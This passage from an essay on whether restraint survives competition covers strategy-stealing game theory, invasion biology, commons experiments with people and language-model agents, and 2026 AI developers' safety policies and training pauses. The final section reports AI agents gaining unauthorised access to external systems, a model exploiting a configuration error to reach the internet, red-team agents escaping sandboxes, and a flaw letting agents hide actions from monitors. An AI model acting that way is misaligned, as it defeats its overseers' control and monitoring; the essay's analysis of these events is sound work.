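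The underlying mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add to 1, so one player can gain only at another's expense. The game is symmetric if swapping the players changes nothing except who gets which share. If one player in a symmetric game of 100 is a rival, the other 99 can each adopt the rival's strategy. All 100 then do equally well on average, so the 99 together get an average of 99% of the total.

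The same reasoning works for larger groups of rivals. If rivals make up a fraction m of the players, the others can form as many groups of the same size as possible and have each group copy the rivals. The rivals' expected share is then at most

1 / ⌊1/m⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

| Rivals' share of the players | Share that copying guarantees the others |
|---|---|
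| 1% | 99% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |
| More than 50% | None |

The last row shows a real limit. In Taylor's example, each player picks one of several actions, and those who picked the most popular action split everything. A coalition with 51% of the players can pick an action at random and all take it. If there are 100 actions, outsiders match it only 1% of the time, so the other 49% of players expect at most 1% of the total. Coordinating in the same way doesn't help them. A group of careful AI developers with a third of the world's computing power would therefore have no guarantee of a proportionate share, even in a perfectly fair contest.

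The guarantee also fails if someone can shrink the total, for example by starting a war, or if a method works less well for the actor who copies it. Dai argued in 2019 that people may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to its users would inherit their mistakes. Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to design the plan. They could ask their AI to acquire influence for them and make sure they stayed in control of it. This works only if their AI is as good at gaining influence for them as a rival AI is at gaining it for itself.

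Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption might fail, and in the later discussion he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Some researchers use the assumption as a checklist, asking why it would fail in a particular case and how much that would matter.

### Which conflicts could a bargain end?

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete, assuming that people can already give AI whatever values they like. He separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is a race that all the participants would rather avoid. Two countries that build huge arsenals out of fear of each other would both prefer smaller arsenals and the money saved, though agreement may be hard to reach.

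The second problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap, so that the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Suppose a utilitarian is racing for galaxies against a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need matter for their projects, so both would be glad to stop burning it. But a rival with locust values would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith argues that no bargain can prevent this, because the rival wants the burning itself.

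In the earlier contest for a second galaxy, a Locust would burn its whole half of the first galaxy, and its opponent's best reply would be to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy and accept 29% of the second. The opponent would end up with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival and 1 with an agreement. If burning more made little difference to the result (r = 0.1 in that model), the opponent would burn only about 0.02 and still get 42% of the second galaxy. Locusts are therefore most dangerous where burning more wins much more territory.

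What a Locust wants also matters. One that enjoys burning resources has no reason to stop, but one that wants territory might accept an agreed border, since fighting there would slow it down elsewhere. Shulman's Locusts, who care about the size of their sphere, are closer to the second kind.

Perhaps there would be few Locusts of either kind. Carlsmith admits that he picked the most troublesome rival from all possible values, which he calls a little unfair, and that real competition might never produce it. But he also expects pressure toward such values, because an actor that starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values it only as a means. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that space would favour defenders, and estimated that leaving Locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. That estimate seems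 to assume that almost all of the future's value would be lost if defenders lack the advantage, and almost none if they have it.

### Costs that only careful actors bear

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith also lists more familiar handicaps. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a careful actor isn't. The most effective way to gain power might involve exploitation or tyranny, and a careful actor that copied it would cause the harm it meant to prevent. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, but he considers this weak evidence that no harsher system could do better.

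Some careful actors also have people to protect. An AI system that doesn't care about any living thing can use a biological weapon without fear for its own side, while its opponents have to keep human bodies alive. One defender of the strategy-stealing assumption accepts that copying a rival's strategy might mean staying in a sealed bunker and limiting exposure to outside ideas. People who lived like that might keep their share of the universe, but they would give up most of the choices they now have, possibly including the chance to reflect freely.

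Reflection also takes time and resources. An actor that never asks whether its method is wrong can act sooner, even if it would be horrified by the answer. One that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't have to spend resources keeping their values stable. Shulman's figure of one trillionth includes only the resources needed to store an instruction.

How much these delays matter depends on whether they happen once or repeatedly. If a civilisation with no rivals spends a century thinking before its first launch, it ends up about 100 light-years behind. If its reachable region has a radius of 10 billion light-years, it loses about 3 parts in 100 million of the volume. But if a neighbour launches during that century, the neighbour may enclose it. A check that delays every generation of probes is worse than a single delay, because the delays add up.

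After the talk, a questioner pointed out that actors with bad values may also have things they refuse to do. Carlsmith agreed that a rival could have the same constraints or need to protect the same vulnerable people. The strategy-stealing assumption can hold even if good values are a handicap, as long as they are no greater a handicap than the values of the rivals who actually appear.

### A threat that careful actors can't copy

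In 2026, Wei Dai objected that people in AI safety rely on the assumption too much, because the world in general and technological races in particular are plainly not zero-sum. He gave a simple game in which the more tolerant player loses out even though it can make the same moves as its opponent.

At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and both losing at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same three choices, except that the button gives B the 60% chance. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

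| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| A surrenders | 2 | 3 |
| A presses | 1.8 | 0 |
| A passes, B presses | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both pass | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If A passes, B does better to press, because 1.8 is more than 1.5. A can foresee this, so it is choosing among outcomes worth 2, 1.8 and 1.2 to it, and it surrenders to get the 2. A would have preferred mutual restraint, but it cannot expect B to show restraint. A could copy B's threat by pressing first, but it has more to lose from the 40% chance of disaster, since it would be fairly content with B's victory.

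If A were less tolerant of B's victory, it would protect its bargaining position but put everyone at risk. If A valued B's victory at only 1, it would press the button, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost. The game shows that a player who minds destruction more can end up with less, even when every player has the same moves, but it doesn't show that careful actors should care less about their rivals' success.

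Dai listed other ways a contest can fail to be zero-sum. War could destroy resources even for the winner, and the possibility of war lets reckless actors use threats that altruistic ones can't make credibly. Resources may also be worth more when combined. For example, the entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so if two equal owners kept their matter apart, a use that depended on this would yield half as much in total. He also cited his own failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies.

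A defender of the assumption replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be mostly zero-sum for those who care about long-run resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If advanced actors could trigger it, one with very few resources could threaten everyone. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy because he thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely.

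Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too. Nobody presses the button, and neither player could do better without the other doing worse. B still wins because of what it would have done without a deal. Easy bargaining can therefore prevent waste without giving careful actors the share that the strategy-stealing assumption promises. Those who care mainly about avoiding disaster may accept that, but those who were counting on their share to keep options open have lost part of what they were competing for.

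### Which options does expansion close?

An actor that expands first can still choose later how to use its resources. But it may lose other choices on the way, like the owner who cleared an old forest and reinvested the proceeds.

Colonising space closes the option of leaving it alone, an option some people think valuable. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided it. Shulman's probes would preserve part of the choice, since a civilisation could later signal them to build nothing. But the signal could not undo the launch, restore the fuel or stop rivals who had set out in response. Anyone who wants a civilisation to decide whether to expand has to get it to do so before it launches anything.

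The same is true of building a dangerous AI system. Suppose a developer thinks people should have several more years to decide whether anyone should build an AI system that can do nearly all AI research by itself. It expects a rival to build such a system within a year, so it copies the rival's plan and finishes first. It intends to keep the system private and decide later what to use it for.

| Choice | After the developer has built the system |
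|---|---|
| What to use the system and its profits for | Open, if the developer controls both |
| Whether to sell access | Open, although competitors may force the decision |
| Whether to publish the weights | Open, unless someone steals them |
| Whether to delete this copy | Open, if the system cannot copy itself elsewhere |
| Whether to let the world decide before anyone builds such a system | Closed |

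Deleting the system would not reopen the last choice, because rivals would know that such a system was possible and former employees would know how to build it. If the system escaped the developer's control, the other choices would close too. The developer might still be right to build it if the rival would certainly have done so, and more carelessly. In that case, the developer would keep its influence over what happens next but give up the delay it originally wanted.

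The strategy-stealing assumption is weakest when a developer is deciding whether to build a system it may not be able to control. The assumption compares people who have AI that reliably works for them with rivals whose AI works for other ends, and this developer doesn't yet have reliable AI. It may preserve its options by copying a rival's investments or factories, but if it also copies the rival's decision to build a system that may be uncontrollable, it takes the same risk of losing everything.

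It is also unclear when "later" would begin. In Shulman's argument, the race ends because physics limits which galaxies can be reached, and eventually none are left to claim. Competition between companies or countries on Earth has no such endpoint. If two developers each plan to slow down once the other is no longer a threat, neither may ever slow down.

### Who would make the later choice?

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) doubts that patient altruists would come out ahead. He accepts that altruism may survive, because some altruists will fight for power as hard as anyone. But he expects it to remain a minority value, since corporations, states and wealthy people can plan strategically too. He doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Selfish people may also become patient if they expect to live for billions of years. His default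 guess is that the balance between egoists and altruists will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people today.

This is a stronger objection to Christiano's 2013 prediction that altruism will become much more influential than to his claim that altruists can keep up. Even a minority could do a lot with its share if it still wanted the same things when the time came to choose.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks preserving goals may be difficult. An advanced AI might be a society of interacting parts with no single explicit goal, and its values could shift as the parts changed. Software is also easier to edit than a brain. He quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI that modifies itself a billion times, with an independent chance of error each time, is practically certain to go wrong unless it can prove its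 changes correct. If each change carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the AI would have a 37% chance of making all of them without error. At one in 100 million, the chance would be about 0.005%. Tomasik adds that competing AIs may have to improve themselves faster than they can check the results.

Actors who have deliberately left their aims undecided also have a harder time telling whether competition has influenced them. An actor with a fixed goal can compare each new version of itself with a stored copy of the goal. An undecided actor wants its opinions to change for good reasons and not because of competition, and comparing them with a stored copy would show that they had changed but not why.

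It might help to preserve the minds of the people who are supposed to choose. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that future technology could store entire human minds, so that people could later ask them about a decision. This would provide a check on drift in values, as long as whoever held power still wanted to consult the stored minds.

Keeping power that long is uncertain too. In 2014, Christiano argued that owners might keep a constant share of the world's wealth once machines did the work and took on their owners' values, but he agreed that the share would be constant only on average, because some investments would do better than others. Tomasik adds that wars and revolutions destroy property unevenly, and that coalitions may form to take wealth from one group. On average, a 10% chance of owning the whole world is the same as a guaranteed 10% of it. But an owner with the guaranteed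 share could protect one valley or argue for delay, while an owner with only the chance would end up with no say nine times out of ten.

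## Is restraint outcompeted in experiments?

Nobody can test Hanson's leading-edge rule in space, but biologists can watch animals spread over land and make viruses compete for the same bacteria. Other researchers have given groups of people, and more recently groups of AI agents, a shared resource they could use up or leave for later. Restraint lost in some of these experiments and survived in others. A single change in the set-up reversed the result with viruses and people.

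### Toads and beetles at the frontier

In 1935, people released cane toads in north-eastern Australia to control insect pests on farms. The toads advanced about 6 miles a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, but were advancing about 30 miles a year by the time Phillips and colleagues (2006) studied them. The researchers waited about 40 miles east of Darwin, in an area the toads had not yet reached. According to the news site Live Science, the first toads to arrive had legs up to 6% longer than average, and shorter-legged ones followed.

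Biologists call the likely cause spatial sorting. Only toads that travel far reach the front, so they mate with one another, and their offspring start out there with the traits that got their parents that far. This can happen even if a toad gains nothing by being in front. Fast reproduction also helps, because the front is uncrowded.

Leg length is only indirect evidence of speed. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Toads moved little in their native range, in Hawaii and in eastern Australia, but daily movement rose from about 20 metres to about 200 as they crossed tropical Australia. Studies of offspring raised in captivity indicate that toads inherit some of this behaviour, so local conditions alone don't explain it. *It is lonely at the front* (Hudson, Brown and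 Shine, 2016) found a more complicated pattern in the leg lengths of more than 3,000 toads. Relative to body size, legs were shortest in populations that had arrived 11 to 20 years earlier and longer again at the invasion front, but the males with the longest legs lived in long-settled areas.

The frontier did not speed up everywhere. Toads moving south along the east coast still advance less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because cold nights slow them. In Hawaii, toads had little empty habitat left to invade, and porous volcanic soil makes long journeys risky. Selection for speed therefore needed a long stretch of suitable open ground. Hanson's colonists would need the same, and a practical limit on probe speed might hold them back much as cold holds back the toads.

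The best travellers may also be worse at populating the places they reach. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected over 1,200 toads from one site and found that the toads' bodies and reproductive traits changed rapidly in the three years after the first toads arrived. That fits Hanson's later view that the race determines who settles a region but not what happens there afterwards.

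The toad invasion happened once, with no control group, so biologists have repeated the process in the laboratory. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through identical artificial landscapes. In some populations, they disrupted spatial sorting so that the fastest beetles did not keep breeding together at the front. After ten generations, the other populations had spread 8.9% farther. Weiss-Lehman et al. (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, compared 28 ordinary populations with 29 shuffled ones and also found that evolution raised the average speed of spread.

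Evidence from plants is less clear. *Rapid changes in seed dispersal traits may modify plant responses*, a review, describes an invasive plant in China that dispersed better at the edge of its range, and attributes this to selection. But when researchers grew plants from along the invasion route together in a garden, the plants' seed traits weren't significantly related to how far the invasion had spread.

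An extra 8.9% is a modest gain, although over enough generations it would leave slower lineages far behind. More surprisingly, sorting in Ochocki and Miller's experiment made the spread 41 times as variable. Populations that started out alike ended up with different frontiers, so even if selection favours speed on average, it may be hard to predict how fast a particular frontier will move. This unpredictability matters more for space, where there would be only one race and perhaps very few generations.

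These experiments support the claim that frontiers select for speed. They provide little evidence about restraint in using resources, because a toad that stays near its shelter is not saving anything for later.

### Viruses that leave hosts for later

Viruses that infect bacteria can overuse their supply of hosts. Kerr and colleagues (2006) kept the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it, T4, in a large network of small, separate populations, and varied how the microbes migrated between them. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when the two shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was restricted to short distances, but rapacious viruses evolved and took over when migrants could go anywhere in the network.

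To see how migration can have this effect, suppose a container with only prudent viruses produces 100 new viruses, while one with any rapacious viruses produces 40, all rapacious. At the start, 10% of all viruses are rapacious.

If ten viruses drawn at random from the whole network settle in each new container, only 35% of the containers will have no rapacious settlers. The prudent share falls from 90% to 57% after one round and to about 1% after two. If instead the kinds start in separate containers and all the settlers in a new container come from a single old one, the prudent share rises from 90% to about 96%, because a prudent container sends out 100 viruses for every 40 from a rapacious one.

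Restraint wins in the second case because the viruses that benefit from it are mostly restrained themselves. But separation alone is not enough. Mutations at a single place in the virus's genome can make it rapacious, so a prudent population may produce rapacious mutants of its own. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that populations must disperse and re-establish themselves often enough that these mutants don't have time to take over. Some migration is also necessary to replace local populations that die out.

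This result is encouraging for space only if overuse reduces the number of probes a colony can send out. A rapacious virus exhausts its hosts and sends out fewer descendants. Restraint helps the virus, and waiting to launch helps Hanson's colonists, because in both cases delay produces more descendants that can settle elsewhere. If a colony could send out more probes by stripping its star system, distance from its neighbours would not favour restraint.

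### People who could leave something for the next group

Unlike viruses, people can care about strangers who come after them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), tested how far this concern goes. Each group of five people represented a generation. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took a total of 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

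A player who took 20 units instead of 10 gained 10 without leaving anyone else in the group worse off. Even so, 68% of players took 10 or less. Their restraint usually failed to save the pool. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a pool, 2 had one in the third generation, and none had one in the fourth. In most groups that exhausted the pool, a minority of players was responsible.

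The researchers then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, so three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones. With voting, all 20 pools survived through every generation. Voting also raised the proportion of cooperators to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think some players are willing to hold back only if they know others can't take advantage of them.

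A rough calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that players decide independently and that cooperators take exactly 10 units.

| Proportion who cooperate | Chance the pool survives if everyone must cooperate | Chance it survives if three of five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from overruling the minority. The rest comes from reassurance, which matters because the pool faces the same risk in every generation.

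The vote worked much less well when some players could ignore it. In another version, three players had to accept the median of their own votes, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 generations. With full voting, 84% of pools survived, but with partial voting only 1.5% did. If the risk was the same in every generation, those figures correspond to survival rates of about 99% and 76% per generation. Because a pool that fails once is lost for good, a 76% rate leaves almost none after 15 generations.

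Groups were also less likely to save the pool when restraint required them to give up more. Even with voting, each cut of ten percentage points in the share a group could safely take lowered the chance of saving the pool by about 15 points. A ten-point cut in the chance of a next generation lowered the chance of saving the pool by only about 5 points.

Weaker measures have had mixed results. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, but this only partly sustained contributions to a good for later groups. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This increased restraint, except when the researchers played recordings of people chatting. They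 suggest that the noise made the group seem larger, so players thought they were less likely to benefit later.

Hauser and colleagues' result depends on conditions that would be hard to reproduce among rival states or companies. Most players wanted to save the pool before they had a vote, and a selfish majority could have voted to exhaust it. The experimenters also enforced the result of the vote, so nobody could cheat or refuse to take part. Hauser and colleagues also found that, across 128 countries, more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, but this correlation does not show that voting caused the difference.

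### AI agents with a shared fishery

Researchers have built similar tests for AI agents, starting with GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used it to test 15 language models. In one scenario, five copies of the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the five can safely take 50 tons a month between them. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The other two scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

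GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and eight of the 13 models in the main results never succeeded. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Survival improved when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and letting agents communicate reduced overuse by 21%.

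Another experiment in the same study added a selfish agent. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish a sustainable pattern before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to about 35. With 15 runs in each condition, the fall in survival is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed its catch with it.

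### Do newer models do better?

Newer models seem better at sustaining a fishery that has enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a version of GovSim where each agent needs 7 units a round to survive. Without binding laws, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left. The average survival rate across the 13 models from 2024 was about 13%. The comparison is imperfect because Rehm changed the rules and used only the fishery, the easiest of the original scenarios. The eight models also don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026.

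The survival results look less impressive if a community counts as surviving only when no agent starves. Rehm measured how often communities met this standard, with and without the power to write binding laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote.

| Supply of fish | Without binding laws | With binding laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for all five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough, if agents save the early surplus | 5% | 5% |
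| Too little for all five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. The second row is more worrying, because a community that planned ahead could have kept everyone alive. The decline with scarcity resembles the Malthusian argument that restraint needs a surplus, although here the agents failed through their own decisions rather than because greedier ones replaced them.

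In the third row, a community had to shrink or find resources outside the lake. Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely approved it. In a separate test, Rehm showed voters versions of the same law. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when it would remove an agent only in a later crisis. The delay made voters more willing to accept an irreversible step, even when they could read the program and describe what it would do.

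Extra reasoning and a treasury of 100 units each raised the rate in the third row from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successes with extra reasoning involved removing members, whereas ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five. Reasoning does not always encourage cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, where each player gains by leaving others to pay.

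Agents may also overuse a resource even when restraint would serve their own goals. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents generate surplus electricity by day, need it at night and share a reserve that renews itself if they use it moderately. Each agent has instructions to maintain its own supply but no instructions to protect the reserve. They overuse it, which the paper describes as self-defeating and a failure of coordination.

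It is unclear how much these results reveal about lasting dispositions. In Rehm's tests, changing one sentence of the prompt could raise agents' willingness to approve their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A developer or customer who writes different instructions could therefore get a very different society from the same model.

### Selection among AI agents

In GovSim, the same agents play every month, so it tests incentives and planning but not selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that included selection. Agents played ten generations of a donor game, in which one player can give something up to help another. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not reliably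 rise among Gemini 1.5 agents.

These results show that the same selection rule can favour cooperation in one population and defection in another. But selection may not have caused the changes. New agents wrote their own strategies, so a model that tended to write kinder strategies each time could have become more cooperative even if survival had been random. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition for comparison and withholds the market's rules from agents so they cannot plan around them.

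Punishment can change which agents spread. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used a game about sharing a restaurant bill, in which agents could imitate more successful ones. When the researchers didn't state what punishment would cost, defectors took over by the second round. Higher stated costs shifted the population to cooperation. The agents reliably followed their assigned strategies, so the result mostly confirms that they respond to the incentives the researchers stated.

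It is unclear whether cooperation survives selection better with newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a bias towards cooperation persists under selection in a population of 12 agents. It contrasts this with earlier work on hundreds of agents, where newer models made outcomes worse for the group. The experiments also used different selection rules, and nobody has yet established whether that or population size matters.

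### How far these contests are from a decisive race

| Competitors | What mattered most | What those who lost out could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Toads and beetles | Open ground and several generations of sorting | Live and breed behind the front |
| Viruses | How far migrants travelled | Recolonise places where others had died out |
| People | Whether the vote bound everyone | Nothing, once a group had exhausted the pool |
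| AI agents | Planning, communication and a surplus | Object or change the rules before a collapse |

None of these experiments is a single decisive race, in which the first actor to move takes the prize and ends the contest. A prudent virus that loses one container can win another, and a slow beetle still has somewhere to live. GovSim agents see one another's catches every month, so they can respond to a greedy one before the fishery collapses. If the first greedy act decided the outcome, they would see it too late to respond. GovSim also gives all its agents equal powers, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. That paper's simulation gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, which is closer to what the winner of a decisive race might be able to do.

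The human experiment comes closest on irreversibility, since one group's choice can close an option for all later groups. But preemption depends on the fear of being too late, and the players had no reason for that fear because taking 20 units earned the same extra 10 whatever the others did. The developers in Vancouver did face rivals who might build first, but each still owned its site after a rival built.

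A closer test would let several players learn more by waiting, but give the whole prize to the first to act and then end the game. Researchers could vary the number of players, how much a bad gamble loses, and how much each player sees of the others' preparations. They would still have to use small prizes, and no laboratory can recreate the fear of losing a country or a company. Repeating the game would also let players punish someone who had rushed, which they couldn't do after a decisive race.

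## What have AI developers done when restraint was costly?

AI developers compete for far more than the small prizes in laboratory games. In 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), held back work that they had strong commercial reasons to continue. The evidence is observational, with no control group, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

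If competition outweighs other motives, we should expect companies to hold back only briefly, make their restraint depend on what rivals do, and abandon it when they lose a lead. If other motives can outweigh competition, we should expect at least one company to accept a lasting disadvantage alone and keep holding back while rivals overtake it. A short pause fits either view, because even a very careful company has no reason to wait once it has fixed the problem. The conditions under which a company would end its pause are more informative than the fact that the pause was short.

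### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. The rules cover dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so they amount to a promise not to take certain irreversible steps too soon.

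However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

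The reasoning resembles the way shared damage cancels out in Tan's model. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, the world faces much of the danger whatever OpenAI does, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, although OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

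Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The third version dropped that promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

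Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because it expected to fall behind by keeping it, much like Bostrom's communities that abandon what they value before anyone overtakes them.

The new policy includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

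| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay as needed to contain the danger, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, are containing the danger | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
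| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other rows. It describes the situation in which a rival is most likely to gain an advantage if a developer waits.

The two companies treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so it must keep them while it is unsure. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that no rival is close or that all of them are careful, which means the promise doesn't apply when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement.

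A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The appendix remained in Anthropic's July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic kept some promises that don't depend on rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. These cost money but don't require the company to stop.

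### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then found signs that its next model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On August 7 it said it would slow Astra's release, and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

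OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

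OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra came out on September 3, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Idle equipment could have cost more. Astra's training used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each cost $3 an hour to rent, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. That is less than 0.01% of the $1.25 trillion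 valuation at which OpenAI was raising money later in the year. Many of the chips were presumably doing other work, and the delay probably hurt OpenAI more than the expense did.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids this extra computing in every training run, so the monitoring matters more to long-run competition than a single pause does.

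It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting the document, eleven days after the company had said that Astra might be at that level. A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused, but others continued if they met the new security requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements after the July incident and decided for itself when it had done enough to release the model. That may have been the right decision, but the rule left the company a lot of freedom.

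The next pause came soon afterwards. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access.

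Outsiders could check only part of this work. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

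### A cancelled model

Stopping training for 11 days doesn't necessarily reduce what customers can buy. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the September pause. It also cancelled a finished product, which is more visible than a pause in training.

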